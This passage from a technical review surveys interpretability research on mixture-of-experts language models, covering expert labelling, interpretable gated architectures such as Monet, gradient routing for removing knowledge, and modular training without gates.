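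Part of the drop comes from the mix of passages. Suppose a label matches 80 percent of the passages it should and 20 percent of those it shouldn't. With ten passages of each kind, it correctly matches 8, wrongly matches 2 and misses 2, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 passages it should match and 85 it shouldn't, it correctly matches 12, wrongly matches 17 and misses 3, for an F1 of 0.55. A label that matched every passage would score 0.67 on the even mix and 0.26 on the uneven one. The newer test also had stricter rules for what counts as a match.

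Herbst and colleagues describe some of their own labelling failures. One OLMoE expert runs before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call" when they follow words like "can" or "to". Its label mentioned only verbs of achievement, because a few of the expert's top snippets contained "defeat" and "prevail". The label fitted only one of the ten test snippets it should have fitted, giving an F1 of 0.18.

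Herbst and colleagues also checked whether a label predicts the expert's effect on the model's output. They picked ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, and a language model wrote 20 test sentences for each of the 30 experts from its label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers then calculated how much each expert in the layer directly added to the target word's score.

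In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight of the layer's 64 experts. Ranking in the top eight is easy, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and idle experts add nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all qualifies. On sentences written for other experts, the labelled expert was idle in 80 percent of cases. An expert with an even share of the tokens would be idle 87.5 percent of the time, so this figure alone does not show that the experts are selective. The evidence for the labels is that the same experts ran consistently on sentences written for them but were usually idle on the others.

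### Unrelated topics in one expert

Text has far more fine-grained topics than any layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. If similar topics share an expert, the expert has a coherent domain, such as medicine. *RouterInterp* proposes an alternative called superposed specialisation, in which each expert handles many largely unrelated topics. This resembles the superposition of features in neurons, and part of the argument for it is the same. A token about bruises rarely also concerns electronics, so an expert can use the same neurons for both topics with little interference. Load balancing also favours this arrangement when a batch of text covers only a few subjects.

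Researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE into latents. For each expert, they estimated how much removing a latent would lower the expert's score relative to the score it needs to be selected. They assigned each latent to at most one expert and kept each expert's 20 strongest latents. A language model described the latents, and a program grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

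An expert's 20 latents fell in 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and in 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. They would all fall in one cluster if the expert had a single narrow domain, and in about 16.6 (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)) if they were assigned at random to 50 equal clusters. Both averages are therefore about a third of the way from the random value to a single cluster.

Both ends of this scale are approximate. A broad domain such as medicine could cover several clusters (anatomy, diseases and procedures, for example), so an expert with a count above 1 may still be coherent. But if the clusters have unequal sizes, random assignment would give fewer than 16.6, and the experts would be closer to random than they seem. Either way, an expert with a count of 11 out of 50 is unlikely to specialise in one subject.

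Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, handles words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", punctuation in code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

A description that lists several topics should predict routing better than one with a single theme. *RouterInterp* tested this by giving a language model examples grouped by latent, for the 45 strongest latents of each expert, and asking it for one combined description. These are the average F1 scores on the 15 and 85 passages:

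| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| accept every passage | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| list of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| label from the expert's strongest outputs (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| description from 45 latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The combined descriptions are the best of these, but they still leave much of the routing unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, the expert did not run in about half of the passages that matched its description. A language model judged which passages matched, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of two people on 150 examples. The people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time and with the model 86 percent, so a person reading the descriptions would probably do about as well as the model.

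The latents predict routing better than any sentence built from them. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a simple classifier that used all 128 active latents of each token predicted the gate's choices with an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.28 when it used only the strongest latent. The gate's choice therefore depends on many features at once, and they can be read from the hidden state. This weakens the conclusion that experts are as hard to understand as hidden states in general, although a classifier with thousands of weights is too large for a person to hold in mind as an explanation.

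### What goes in and what comes out

The tokens an expert receives can be a poor guide to what it does. Herbst and colleagues measured this by sorting the vocabulary of OLMoE into groups of similar tokens. They gave each expert one score for the tokens that the gate sends to it and another for the tokens that its output makes more likely. Each score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's mix of groups and the average mix in its layer. The divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For example, if there are only two groups, brackets and everything else, and brackets make up 10 percent of a layer's tokens and 50 percent of an expert's, the divergence is 0.15. The table shows the scores of three experts, with the vocabulary sorted into 5,000 groups.

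| OLMoE expert | Tokens routed in | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| closes LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| completes terms from role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| handles parts of Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives a mix of tokens close to the layer's average and promotes a narrow set of tokens. The games expert receives mostly common words such as "and" and "of", in places where a term like "damage" is likely to follow. A researcher who looked only at the tokens routed to either expert would see almost no specialisation. The expert for names instead receives a distinctive set of word fragments and promotes a varied set of tokens.

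Herbst and colleagues also cite the rise in output scores from coarse to fine groups as evidence that experts have narrow tasks. The LaTeX expert, for example, scores 0.049 with ten groups and 0.349 with 5,000. Part of this rise is automatic, since splitting groups can raise the divergence but never lower it. The low score with ten groups is better evidence that the expert does not cover a broad domain, though the groups come from the model's vocabulary and may not match subjects such as biology.

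Zhuo and colleagues studied the experts' outputs in more detail by finding the latents that each expert dominates, meaning latents that receive at least a fifth of their positive contributions from that expert. Large gate weights do not fully explain which expert dominates. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of a token's eight gate weights averaged 0.23, while the expert that contributed most to an active latent supplied about half of the positive total.

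Most latents have exactly one dominant expert, but each expert dominates many latents. The average expert dominates about 9,170, counting those it shares with other experts, and no expert dominates fewer than 224. An expert can therefore have many jobs even if each latent has only one dominant expert.

The sets of latents that different experts dominate overlap little. In a typical pair of experts, only about one in 10,000 of the latents dominated by either expert is dominated by both, and 40.5 percent of pairs share none. To find out whether a set has a theme, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 of its latents and used a language model to explain each one. For four experts, they then used the model to judge how many explanations fitted a proposed theme. For comparison, they did the same with 2,000 latents drawn from the other 127 experts.

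| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents (%) | Share of other experts' latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| 57 | front-end web development | 78.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | geometry | 78.1 | 2.0 |
| 76 | arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1 | 6.7 |

An expert can therefore hold thousands of latents and still have a subject a person can name. But Zhuo and colleagues report these shares for only four of the 128 experts. They also count each latent equally, however often it is active, so the 86.7 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the expert's work concerns Java. If the other 13.3 percent include latents that are active in all kinds of text, those latents could account for most of the tokens on which the expert matters.

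The language model also gave all 128 experts short labels, based on the most common words in the explanations. Many labels name one subject or one kind of text, such as legal documents or the formatting of citations. Others combine subjects with no obvious connection, such as coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness (expert 72), Python programming and Star Wars (expert 111), and Christian theology and role-playing games (expert 3). The model was instructed to look for what sets an expert apart and to use at most nine words, so the labels probably make experts look more focused than they are. The labels also cannot cover the 25.1 percent of the variation in the layer's output that the sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained.

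### Where the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears when an expert's inputs are considered separately from its outputs. Wang and colleagues found that it is hard to predict from a text's topic which experts will be used on it, and Tian and colleagues found that experts receive overlapping inputs. Both findings are about inputs, so they are compatible with an expert like the LaTeX one, which takes in a wide mix of tokens and produces output that a person can easily name.

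The contrast between 11 clusters per expert and an expert that is 86.7 percent Java is harder to judge, because *RouterInterp* examined the latents that make the gate choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues examined the latents that the expert helps produce. The models also differ in how many experts each layer has, with 32 in gpt-oss-20b, 64 in OLMoE and 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. When a layer has fewer experts, each has to cover more topics. Qwen3-30B-A3B may therefore have more focused experts, as Herbst and colleagues also found with their labels. Even in that model, some labels join algorithms with fitness, as superposed specialisation would predict. Researchers would have to apply both methods to the same expert to separate these explanations, and neither study did.

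*RouterInterp* conflicts with the findings of Herbst and colleagues on whether a description predicts when OLMoE's experts run. A single short label works for the inputs to which an expert responds most strongly but fails for many of its ordinary inputs. The label is therefore useful for finding where an expert has its largest effects. It could mislead someone who plans to remove the expert, since the expert may also have routine functions that the label leaves out.

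### What removing an expert would have to show

If expert 50 is correctly labelled "Java", ablating it (switching it off) should make the model worse at Java but leave it about as good at web code, geometry and other tasks. Ablating expert 57 should make the model worse at web code but not at Java. Together, these results would be a double dissociation. For comparison, researchers would also need to ablate unlabelled experts that handle similar numbers of tokens, because some tasks are more easily disrupted than others.

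The test also has to check whether removing an expert hurts performance on text that its label doesn't cover. If researchers removed expert 72 and tested only code, they would see worse performance on algorithms and might call it an algorithms expert. They would discover that it also handles text about exercise only if they tested that too.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that removing an expert should mainly affect the latents it dominates. This is almost guaranteed within the layer, because the layer's output is a weighted sum and removing an expert removes its term. It is not yet clear whether the model's predictions get worse in the way the explanations of those latents would lead a person to expect. The answer could also depend on what the gate does after the expert is removed. If it can choose the next-ranked expert instead, the test measures how well that expert can replace the removed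 one.

None of the five studies removed a single labelled expert and ran this test. Herbst and colleagues calculated contributions without switching anything off, and they recommend checking labels with ablations. Tian and colleagues replaced experts according to their rank on each token, so their results concern the gate's first and later choices, not any particular expert.

Wang and colleagues removed all but the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b, judging use by a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10 percent. While the model reads a prompt, those layers use nearly the same experts for an exam question and an article about Wimbledon. But the error rose substantially when the text included the model's answers, because the removed experts matter during generation. An ablation test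 that covers only prompts could therefore make an expert look useless when the model needs it to write an answer.

*RouterInterp* also cites two studies of how removing or deactivating experts affects particular abilities. Lasby and colleagues removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its quality on specific tasks such as writing code. Fayyaz and colleagues switched a model's safety refusals on and off by deactivating a small set of experts. Both results show that some experts matter more than others for a given ability, but not that those experts do nothing else.

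## Gated architectures built to be interpretable

An expert in an ordinary gated language model covers many topics, because the model's designers chose the number of experts for speed and accuracy. Other researchers have designed gated networks to be easier to interpret. Some of these networks have far more experts, some force each expert to use few neurons, and some restrict which data each module can learn from. Several of the designers also switched off labelled modules and checked which abilities the network lost, a test missing from the studies of ordinary experts.

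### Monet: many experts from few parameters

Park, Ahn and colleagues built a language model with 262,144 experts in every layer (*Monet*, 2025). They argue that a layer with few experts forces each one to cover unrelated concepts.

Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory. An expert has a bottom layer, which turns a hidden state of *d* numbers into *m* neuron values, and a top layer, which turns those values back into *d* numbers. *N* separate experts therefore need 2·*N*·*m*·*d* weights. With *d* = 2,048 and only one neuron per expert, 262,144 experts would need about 1.07 billion weights per layer.

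Monet instead stores 512 bottom layers and 512 top layers, and counts every pairing of the two as an expert. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from 2·√*N*·*m*·*d* weights, or about 2.1 million in the same example. Leaving out constant offsets, the expert that joins bottom layer *i* to top layer *j* computes

*E*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = *V*ⱼ · σ(*U*ᵢ*x*)

where *U*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ are the weights of the two layers and σ is the activation function.

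The gate scores the bottom and top layers separately, and an expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Suppose the gate gives bottom layers 3 and 8 the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and top layers 5 and 7 the weights 0.6 and 0.4. Four experts are then active:

- expert (3, 5): 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- expert (3, 7): 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- expert (8, 5): 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- expert (8, 7): 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

The program blends the two bottom layers' results once, in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, and passes the blend to both top layers, so it doesn't have to run the four experts one by one.

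This saving makes the experts less independent. Expert (3, 5) has no weights of its own, because it shares its bottom layer with 511 other experts and its top layer with a different 511. The gate in the example also cannot run experts (3, 5) and (8, 7) without running (3, 7) and (8, 5). Monet loosens this restriction by using several gates side by side.

The design reduces accuracy only slightly. Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary dense models on the same 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. The better of two Monet versions scored 47.8 percent with 1.4 billion parameters, and a dense model of similar size scored 48.4. At about 4 billion parameters, the scores were 51.1 and 52.0. Adding sparse autoencoders to a finished model reduced accuracy much more. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B with an autoencoder's reconstructions,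 its average fell from 57.1 to 47.3.

The evidence that individual experts are readable consists of selected examples. One expert responds to chemical formulas and another to the names of US states. Park and colleagues present two experts that respond to "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", as a sign that experts respond to meaning rather than spelling. But seven of the ten tokens that the "Bay Area" expert responds to most strongly are "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". The researchers also had a chat version of Monet describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", it produced four descriptions of membranes and other tissues, none of which mentioned cartilage.

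### Removing knowledge from Monet

The removal tests are stronger evidence. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a school subject if the gate was at least twice as likely to use it for that subject as for any other. They then deleted each subject's experts in turn and retested the model on all 14 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated the test on OLMoE, deleting the most active expert for each subject, and on a dense model, deleting selected neurons. The table shows the results averaged over the 14 subjects.

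| Model | Drop on the removed subject (points) | Average drop on the other 13 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| dense model | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Removing experts from Monet had the most selective effect, but it removed only part of the knowledge. A Monet model with 1.4 billion parameters scores about 35 percent on this exam, and guessing scores 25, so a drop of 2.7 points is about a quarter of what the model could lose. The drop varied by subject, from 5.5 points for chemistry to 0.8 for law. The comparison with OLMoE partly reflects how the researchers chose experts. No OLMoE expert met the standard they had used for Monet, so they used a cruder one.

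A version of Monet trained on code gave clearer results. Deleting its Python experts lowered its success rate on Python problems by 30.6 points and raised its rate on Java by 0.6. Deleting its Java experts lowered its success rate on Java by 20.4 points and on Python by 5.3. This is a double dissociation, and it scores about 0.15 on the index of Saha and colleagues.

Park and colleagues also deleted the experts whose gate weights rose most with the toxicity of the text. Removing 4.1 percent of experts lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 93 to 77 percent on prompts that invite one, while the average benchmark score stayed at 47.8 percent. Removing 14.4 percent lowered the chance to 56 percent and the average score to 46.7 percent.

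These tests measure how well people can edit the model's behaviour, but not whether a person can predict what a single expert does, because the researchers chose whole groups of experts from routing statistics without using descriptions of individual experts. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a status report from someone building on Monet, still treats readable experts as a bet, and adds that a failure would help explain why such units are harder to build in than to extract afterwards.

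### Wide layers with few active neurons

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looks for interpretable neurons inside the experts. The researchers first trained small language models on written records of chess games, because the board position gives a correct list of features to check neurons against. For each board property, they found the neuron that best detected it, then averaged the F1 scores over all the properties.

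Wider layers scored higher, and activating fewer neurons usually helped too, though the sparsest models did not always score best. A model with a layer 16 times as wide as its input scored 0.53, while a model with a layer four times as wide as its input scored 0.45 with a sparse autoencoder, at a similar total number of parameters. Wider layers may score higher partly because they have more neurons to search, as in the probing study by Herbst and colleagues.

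If we place the neurons of all the experts in a mixture of experts side by side and multiply each by its expert's gate weight, we get one wide layer in which most neurons are zero. Yang and colleagues modified this design in MoE-X. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, and its gate favours the experts that will have the fewest active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of the gate, so the program estimates the count. It treats the weights leading into an expert's neurons as random draws from a bell curve. For a given input, the neurons' values before ReLU then also follow a bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that the program calculates from averages of the weights. The expected number of active neurons among *D* is

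*D* · Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose two experts have 1,000 neurons each. If μ/σ is −1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the program expects 159 and 691 active neurons and prefers the first expert. Training can raise an expert's gate weight only by changing the weights that make its neurons active, so it also pushes the experts towards sparser activity.

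This gate's rule fits in one sentence, which is rare. But the rule concerns only the number of active neurons, so it does not show which subjects an expert will receive.

Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2, an older dense model, and scores higher on interpretability than sparse autoencoders. The interpretability score for chess measures how cleanly single neurons detect known properties, but not whether the model uses those neurons to choose its moves.

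### Separating where experts write

Mankash and colleagues designed the Mixture of Wide Experts to make a layer's summed outputs easier to read than in the standard mixture they had examined. Each of its 768 experts reads the whole hidden state but writes to only one of the layer's 768 output numbers, so no two experts in a layer write to the same place.

The design scored 0.52 on the specificity of descriptions of single output numbers, compared with 0.37 for the dense model and 0.27 for the standard mixture. A sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model's outputs scored 0.49, so the new design was about as readable without an extra network. After a random rotation, the new design's score fell to 0.38, which confirms that its readable units are the individual output numbers.

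The design had slightly lower prediction error than the dense model, which did about the same amount of computation per token, but it ran about 2 percent slower. The standard mixture predicted much better than both. Its loss was 2.22 against 2.42 for the new design, so the new design's perplexity was about 22 percent higher. The standard mixture also had a third more parameters.

Mankash and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions helped them change the model's behaviour. They labelled nearly all of the model's output numbers before picking an example. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. Setting four active outputs with labels such as "measurement numbers" to zero lowered this only to 0.670, so the model had other ways to reach the answer. Adding seven values from the right-angle prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the top prediction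 from "sides" to "degrees", and none of 500 random sets of the same size did so. However, the researchers chose the prompts and the strength of the change while building the example.

In a second test, a detector that read 15 output numbers flagged dangerous requests, and the program then added seven stored values to push the model towards refusing. The model began a refusal for 99 of 100 dangerous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same method produced only two refusals in the dense model. The test examined only the next word, which was "not" in every successful case, and covered one type of dangerous request.

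### Replacing a trained layer with many sublayers

The designs described so far require training a new model. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces single layers of already trained models with gated versions trained to give the same output. This method, Mixture of Decoders, is an alternative to the transcoder, a very wide layer in which only a few neurons are active at a time.

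A transcoder is often inaccurate because each neuron adds one fixed direction to the output. If 32 neurons are active, the output can only be a combination of 32 directions, even if the model's hidden states have 768 dimensions. Mixture of Decoders keeps the original layer's dense neurons and makes the step after them sparse. A gate selects a few experts from tens of thousands, and each expert is a complete linear map from the neurons to the output.

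Storing every map separately would again take too many weights. For GPT-2, 21,490 experts that each connect 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs would need about 51 billion. Oldfield and colleagues therefore use one shared map for all the experts and give each expert only 768 numbers, which rescale the shared map's outputs. This takes 768 × (21,490 + 3,072), or about 19 million weights.

For example, suppose the shared map outputs (4, 1). An expert with the scales (2, 0.5) turns this into (8, 0.5), and one with the scales (0.5, 3) turns it into (2, 3). If the gate gives both a weight of 1, the layer returns their sum, (10, 3.5). Rescaling by nonzero numbers never reduces the number of independent directions a map can produce, so each expert can be as expressive as the original layer.

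Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, it preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did. The method performed about as well as existing ones on 34 tasks that tested how well single experts detected a concept or steered the model's text.

In both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, a replacement layer has about eight times as many weights as the layer it replaces. It has 37.7 million weights in GPT-2, including the gate, and 604 million in Llama-3.2-3B. The method also leaves part of the computation unexplained, because even if a person learns when an expert is active, the expert only rescales the result of a dense calculation that is as entangled as before.

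### Readable experts and an unreadable gate

Another way to build a readable mixture is to use experts that people already understand. The experts in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) are simple models, and an assignment module picks one of them for each input. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines three kinds of simple expert, including decision trees and linear classifiers, because one kind may not suit every region of the data.

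If a linear expert predicts whether a customer will repay a loan, a person can see how much each fact about the customer counted. But the person also needs to know why the gate picked that expert, and the assignment module in the 2022 design can be a deep network. *CoCoAFusE* (2025) points out that a mixture can shift complexity from the experts to the gate by giving each expert a simpler problem.

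In an extreme case, a mixture might have two experts, one that always outputs "repay" and one that always outputs "default". Both are easy to understand, and removing either has a predictable effect. But the gate makes the whole decision, so if it is a deep network, the mixture is as hard to understand as that network. A description of each expert is therefore useful only along with a description of the gate. *RouterInterp* calls the routing of language models a previously uninterpretable component.

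A simple gate avoids the problem but limits how the mixture can divide the data. *Effective and Interpretable Outcome Prediction by Training Sparse Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2024) uses a linear gate and linear experts, and prunes each to a few input features. A person can then understand both the choice of expert and the prediction. This works for tables of named features, such as a customer's income and age. In a language model, the gate's input is a hidden state whose entries have no names, so even a linear gate is hard to explain.

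### Choosing where knowledge is stored

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets a person choose what each module learns, whereas all of the methods above leave this to training. The person labels some of the training data and specifies which part of the network each label may change. The network processes every input as usual, but when the program calculates the corrections, it sets them to zero for the parts that should not learn from that input. In Whitney's network, a low gate weight protects a module in the same way, but the gate has to learn which module to protect.

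In the first test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redrew them. Cloud and colleagues trained the first 16 numbers only on images of 0 to 4 and the last 16 only on images of 5 to 9, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to redraw the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers held little information about those digits.

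A test on language models gave a less clean result. The researchers trained a 700-million-parameter model and sent the corrections for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a few reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged general ability more than knowledge of biology. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training on two biology documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the removal on biology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text.

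Gradient routing is most useful when some of the data is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues tested it on children's stories by trying to remove a model's knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but the model performed somewhat worse on other stories. They attribute the better removal to absorption, which means that once the reserved neurons can handle the labelled stories, they also help with the unlabelled ones. The rest of the network then makes smaller errors on the unlabelled stories, so it learns less from them.

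They also combined the method with a gate. A program moved around a small grid with two kinds of target, one wanted and one unwanted, and most training attempts had no record of which kind it had reached. When there was a record, only the expert for that kind of target learned, and the gate learned to pick that expert. After training, the researchers used only the expert for wanted targets. With records for 5 percent of attempts, this approach did about as well as other methods with six times as many records.

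An outside test was less favourable. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applied a similar method to passages repeated in the training data, and tried to confine the memorised text to reserved neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them did more damage to its predictions on new text as training went on.

### How much knowledge leaks

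In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved part. Their version of the method blocks weight changes directly, because the earlier version still let some of the labelled data change weights outside the reserved part. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved a small part of it for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. They then deleted the reserved part and compared the model's remaining knowledge of Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish.

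In one case, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

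Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method made training on other subjects about 5 percent less efficient. They then trained the model on biology again to see how fast the knowledge came back. The model needed 350 steps to match an unrestricted model, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. When the researchers instead suppressed a model's biology knowledge after training, using a method called RMU, it recovered in 50 steps. All of these models are very small by current standards.

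Two later methods apply the idea to more flexible and much larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds several small modules to each layer, one for each restricted kind of data. Labels, rather than a trained gate, determine which module learns. The developer can switch each module on or off for particular groups of users.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, apply the method to mixtures of experts that are already trained. They add eight new experts to every layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the old ones. Extra penalties train the gate to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The developer can then delete the new experts before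 releasing the model.

This relocation left most of the knowledge outside the new experts in one case that Jin and colleagues describe in detail. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 percent, the model Intern-S2 scored 79.4 percent after relocation and 64.3 percent after the researchers deleted the new experts, so it kept 72 percent of its margin above guessing. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts had almost no effect, so the new experts held some of the knowledge. The rest was in the old experts, attention and other shared parts, and the researchers removed most of it by applying RMU to the old experts.

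The table gives scores on the biology test after this cleanup. The last two columns give scores after another 250 million tokens of ordinary training, for their method and for RMU alone.

| Model | Original (%) | New experts kept (%) | New experts deleted (%) | Deleted, after more training (%) | RMU alone, after more training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 78.3 |
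| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 |

In Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back while changing nothing else raises the score by 48.4 points. The method also protects against later training better than RMU alone, although Intern-S2 recovered almost half of what it had lost. In all three models, general knowledge fell by 4 to 6 points on MMLU compared with the original, mostly in biology and health subjects. The later training left out life-science texts, so the figures do not measure how quickly someone who wanted the knowledge back could restore it.

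## Separate units without a gate

A gated network could be easier to understand because its weights sit in separate modules and because its gate switches those modules on and off for each input. Other researchers have tried to get separate modules without a gate. They train neurons to form separate groups, or remove most of the connections between neurons, and then run the whole network on every input. These studies show what separation achieves by itself, but they allow only an indirect comparison with gating because none of them trained a gated network on the same task.

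### Dividing the weights into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons in networks that nobody had trained to form them. They treat a network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and a line for each connection. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight, so a weight of −2 counts as much as a weight of 2. A good division has strong lines inside the groups and weak lines between them. The normalised cut scores a division into groups *X*₁ to *X*ₖ:

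n-cut = Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave group *i*. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), is the sum of the strengths of all the lines at each neuron in the group, so a line between two neurons in the same group counts twice. For example, if two groups each have internal lines with a total strength of 4, and the lines between the groups have a total strength of 2, then each group has a volume of 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, so on average 20 percent of a group's connection strength leads out of it.

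Checking every possible division would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which turns each neuron into a point based on its connections and groups nearby points. Because any network with uneven weights has some division that looks good, they also shuffled the weights within each layer, divided the shuffled copies in the same way and compared their scores with the original network's.

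An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives results for four groups of networks that classified small pictures. The researchers had pruned 90 percent of the networks' weights and had trained some of the networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The table shows the share of connection strength that leaves a group of neurons.

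| Pictures | Dropout | Trained network (%) | Shuffled copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits | no | 50 | 51 |
| digits | yes | 46 | 51 |
| clothing | no | 47 | 50 |
| clothing | yes | 43 | 50 |

The share was 57 to 61 percent in untrained networks, so training and pruning made the networks easier to divide. Most of the trained networks also had a lower cut than all 320 of their shuffled copies. But even in the best case, 43 percent of a group's connection strength leads to other groups. The 2020 paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

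Groups can also form when the task has no meaningful parts. In one experiment, networks trained to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random noise had an average cut of 1.88, the same as networks trained on clothing images without dropout. A person who found four groups in a network trained on noise could not name them after parts of the task.

Filan and colleagues found mixed results for convolutional networks, the usual design for images in 2021. Large networks trained on photographs were easier to divide than nearly all their shuffled copies, but small pruned ones were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies.

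A low cut describes the weights, not what the groups compute. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, grouped neurons by function, with some methods using information from the input side of the network and others from the output side. Methods of the same type usually produced similar groups, but there was little agreement between the two types. A single division of a network may therefore not match the structure of both its inputs and its outputs.

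### Charging for the length of connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, tried to produce modules that a person can see in a drawing of the network. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, borrows from brains, where long connections cost energy and space. It gives each neuron a position on a flat sheet, with one row per layer, and charges for every connection:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (length × |weight|)

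The length is *A* times the horizontal distance between the two neurons, plus the distance between the rows. In several experiments, *A* was 2 and the rows were 0.1 apart. A connection straight up to the next row then has a length of 0.1, and one that also crosses half the width of the sheet has a length of 1.1, so the penalty on the same weight is 11 times as large. The program also swaps neurons within a layer from time to time if this lowers the total penalty. Swapping changes the layout but not the function the network computes.

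One network learned two formulas, *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³, and split into two parts with no visible connection between them. Few enough connections remained for Liu and colleagues to write out what some parts compute. One part approximates *x*² as −1.33*x* + 1.84·σ(1.53*x*), where σ(*z*) = *z*/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) is the network's activation function. This gives 0.98 instead of 1 at *x* = 1, and 0.30 instead of 0.25 at *x* = 0.5. A person can predict this part's output from its description, so it passes the strictest test of interpretability, though only in a tiny network. The method raised the error on one formula about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, but lowered accuracy on handwritten digits only from 98.5 to 98.0 percent.

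Modules that look separate can still depend on each other. Another network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three separate modules, but removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. All three worked on the same problem, and Liu and colleagues compare them to voters. Training from different random starting weights produced different patterns of modules, so a drawing of one network may not describe another that does the same task.

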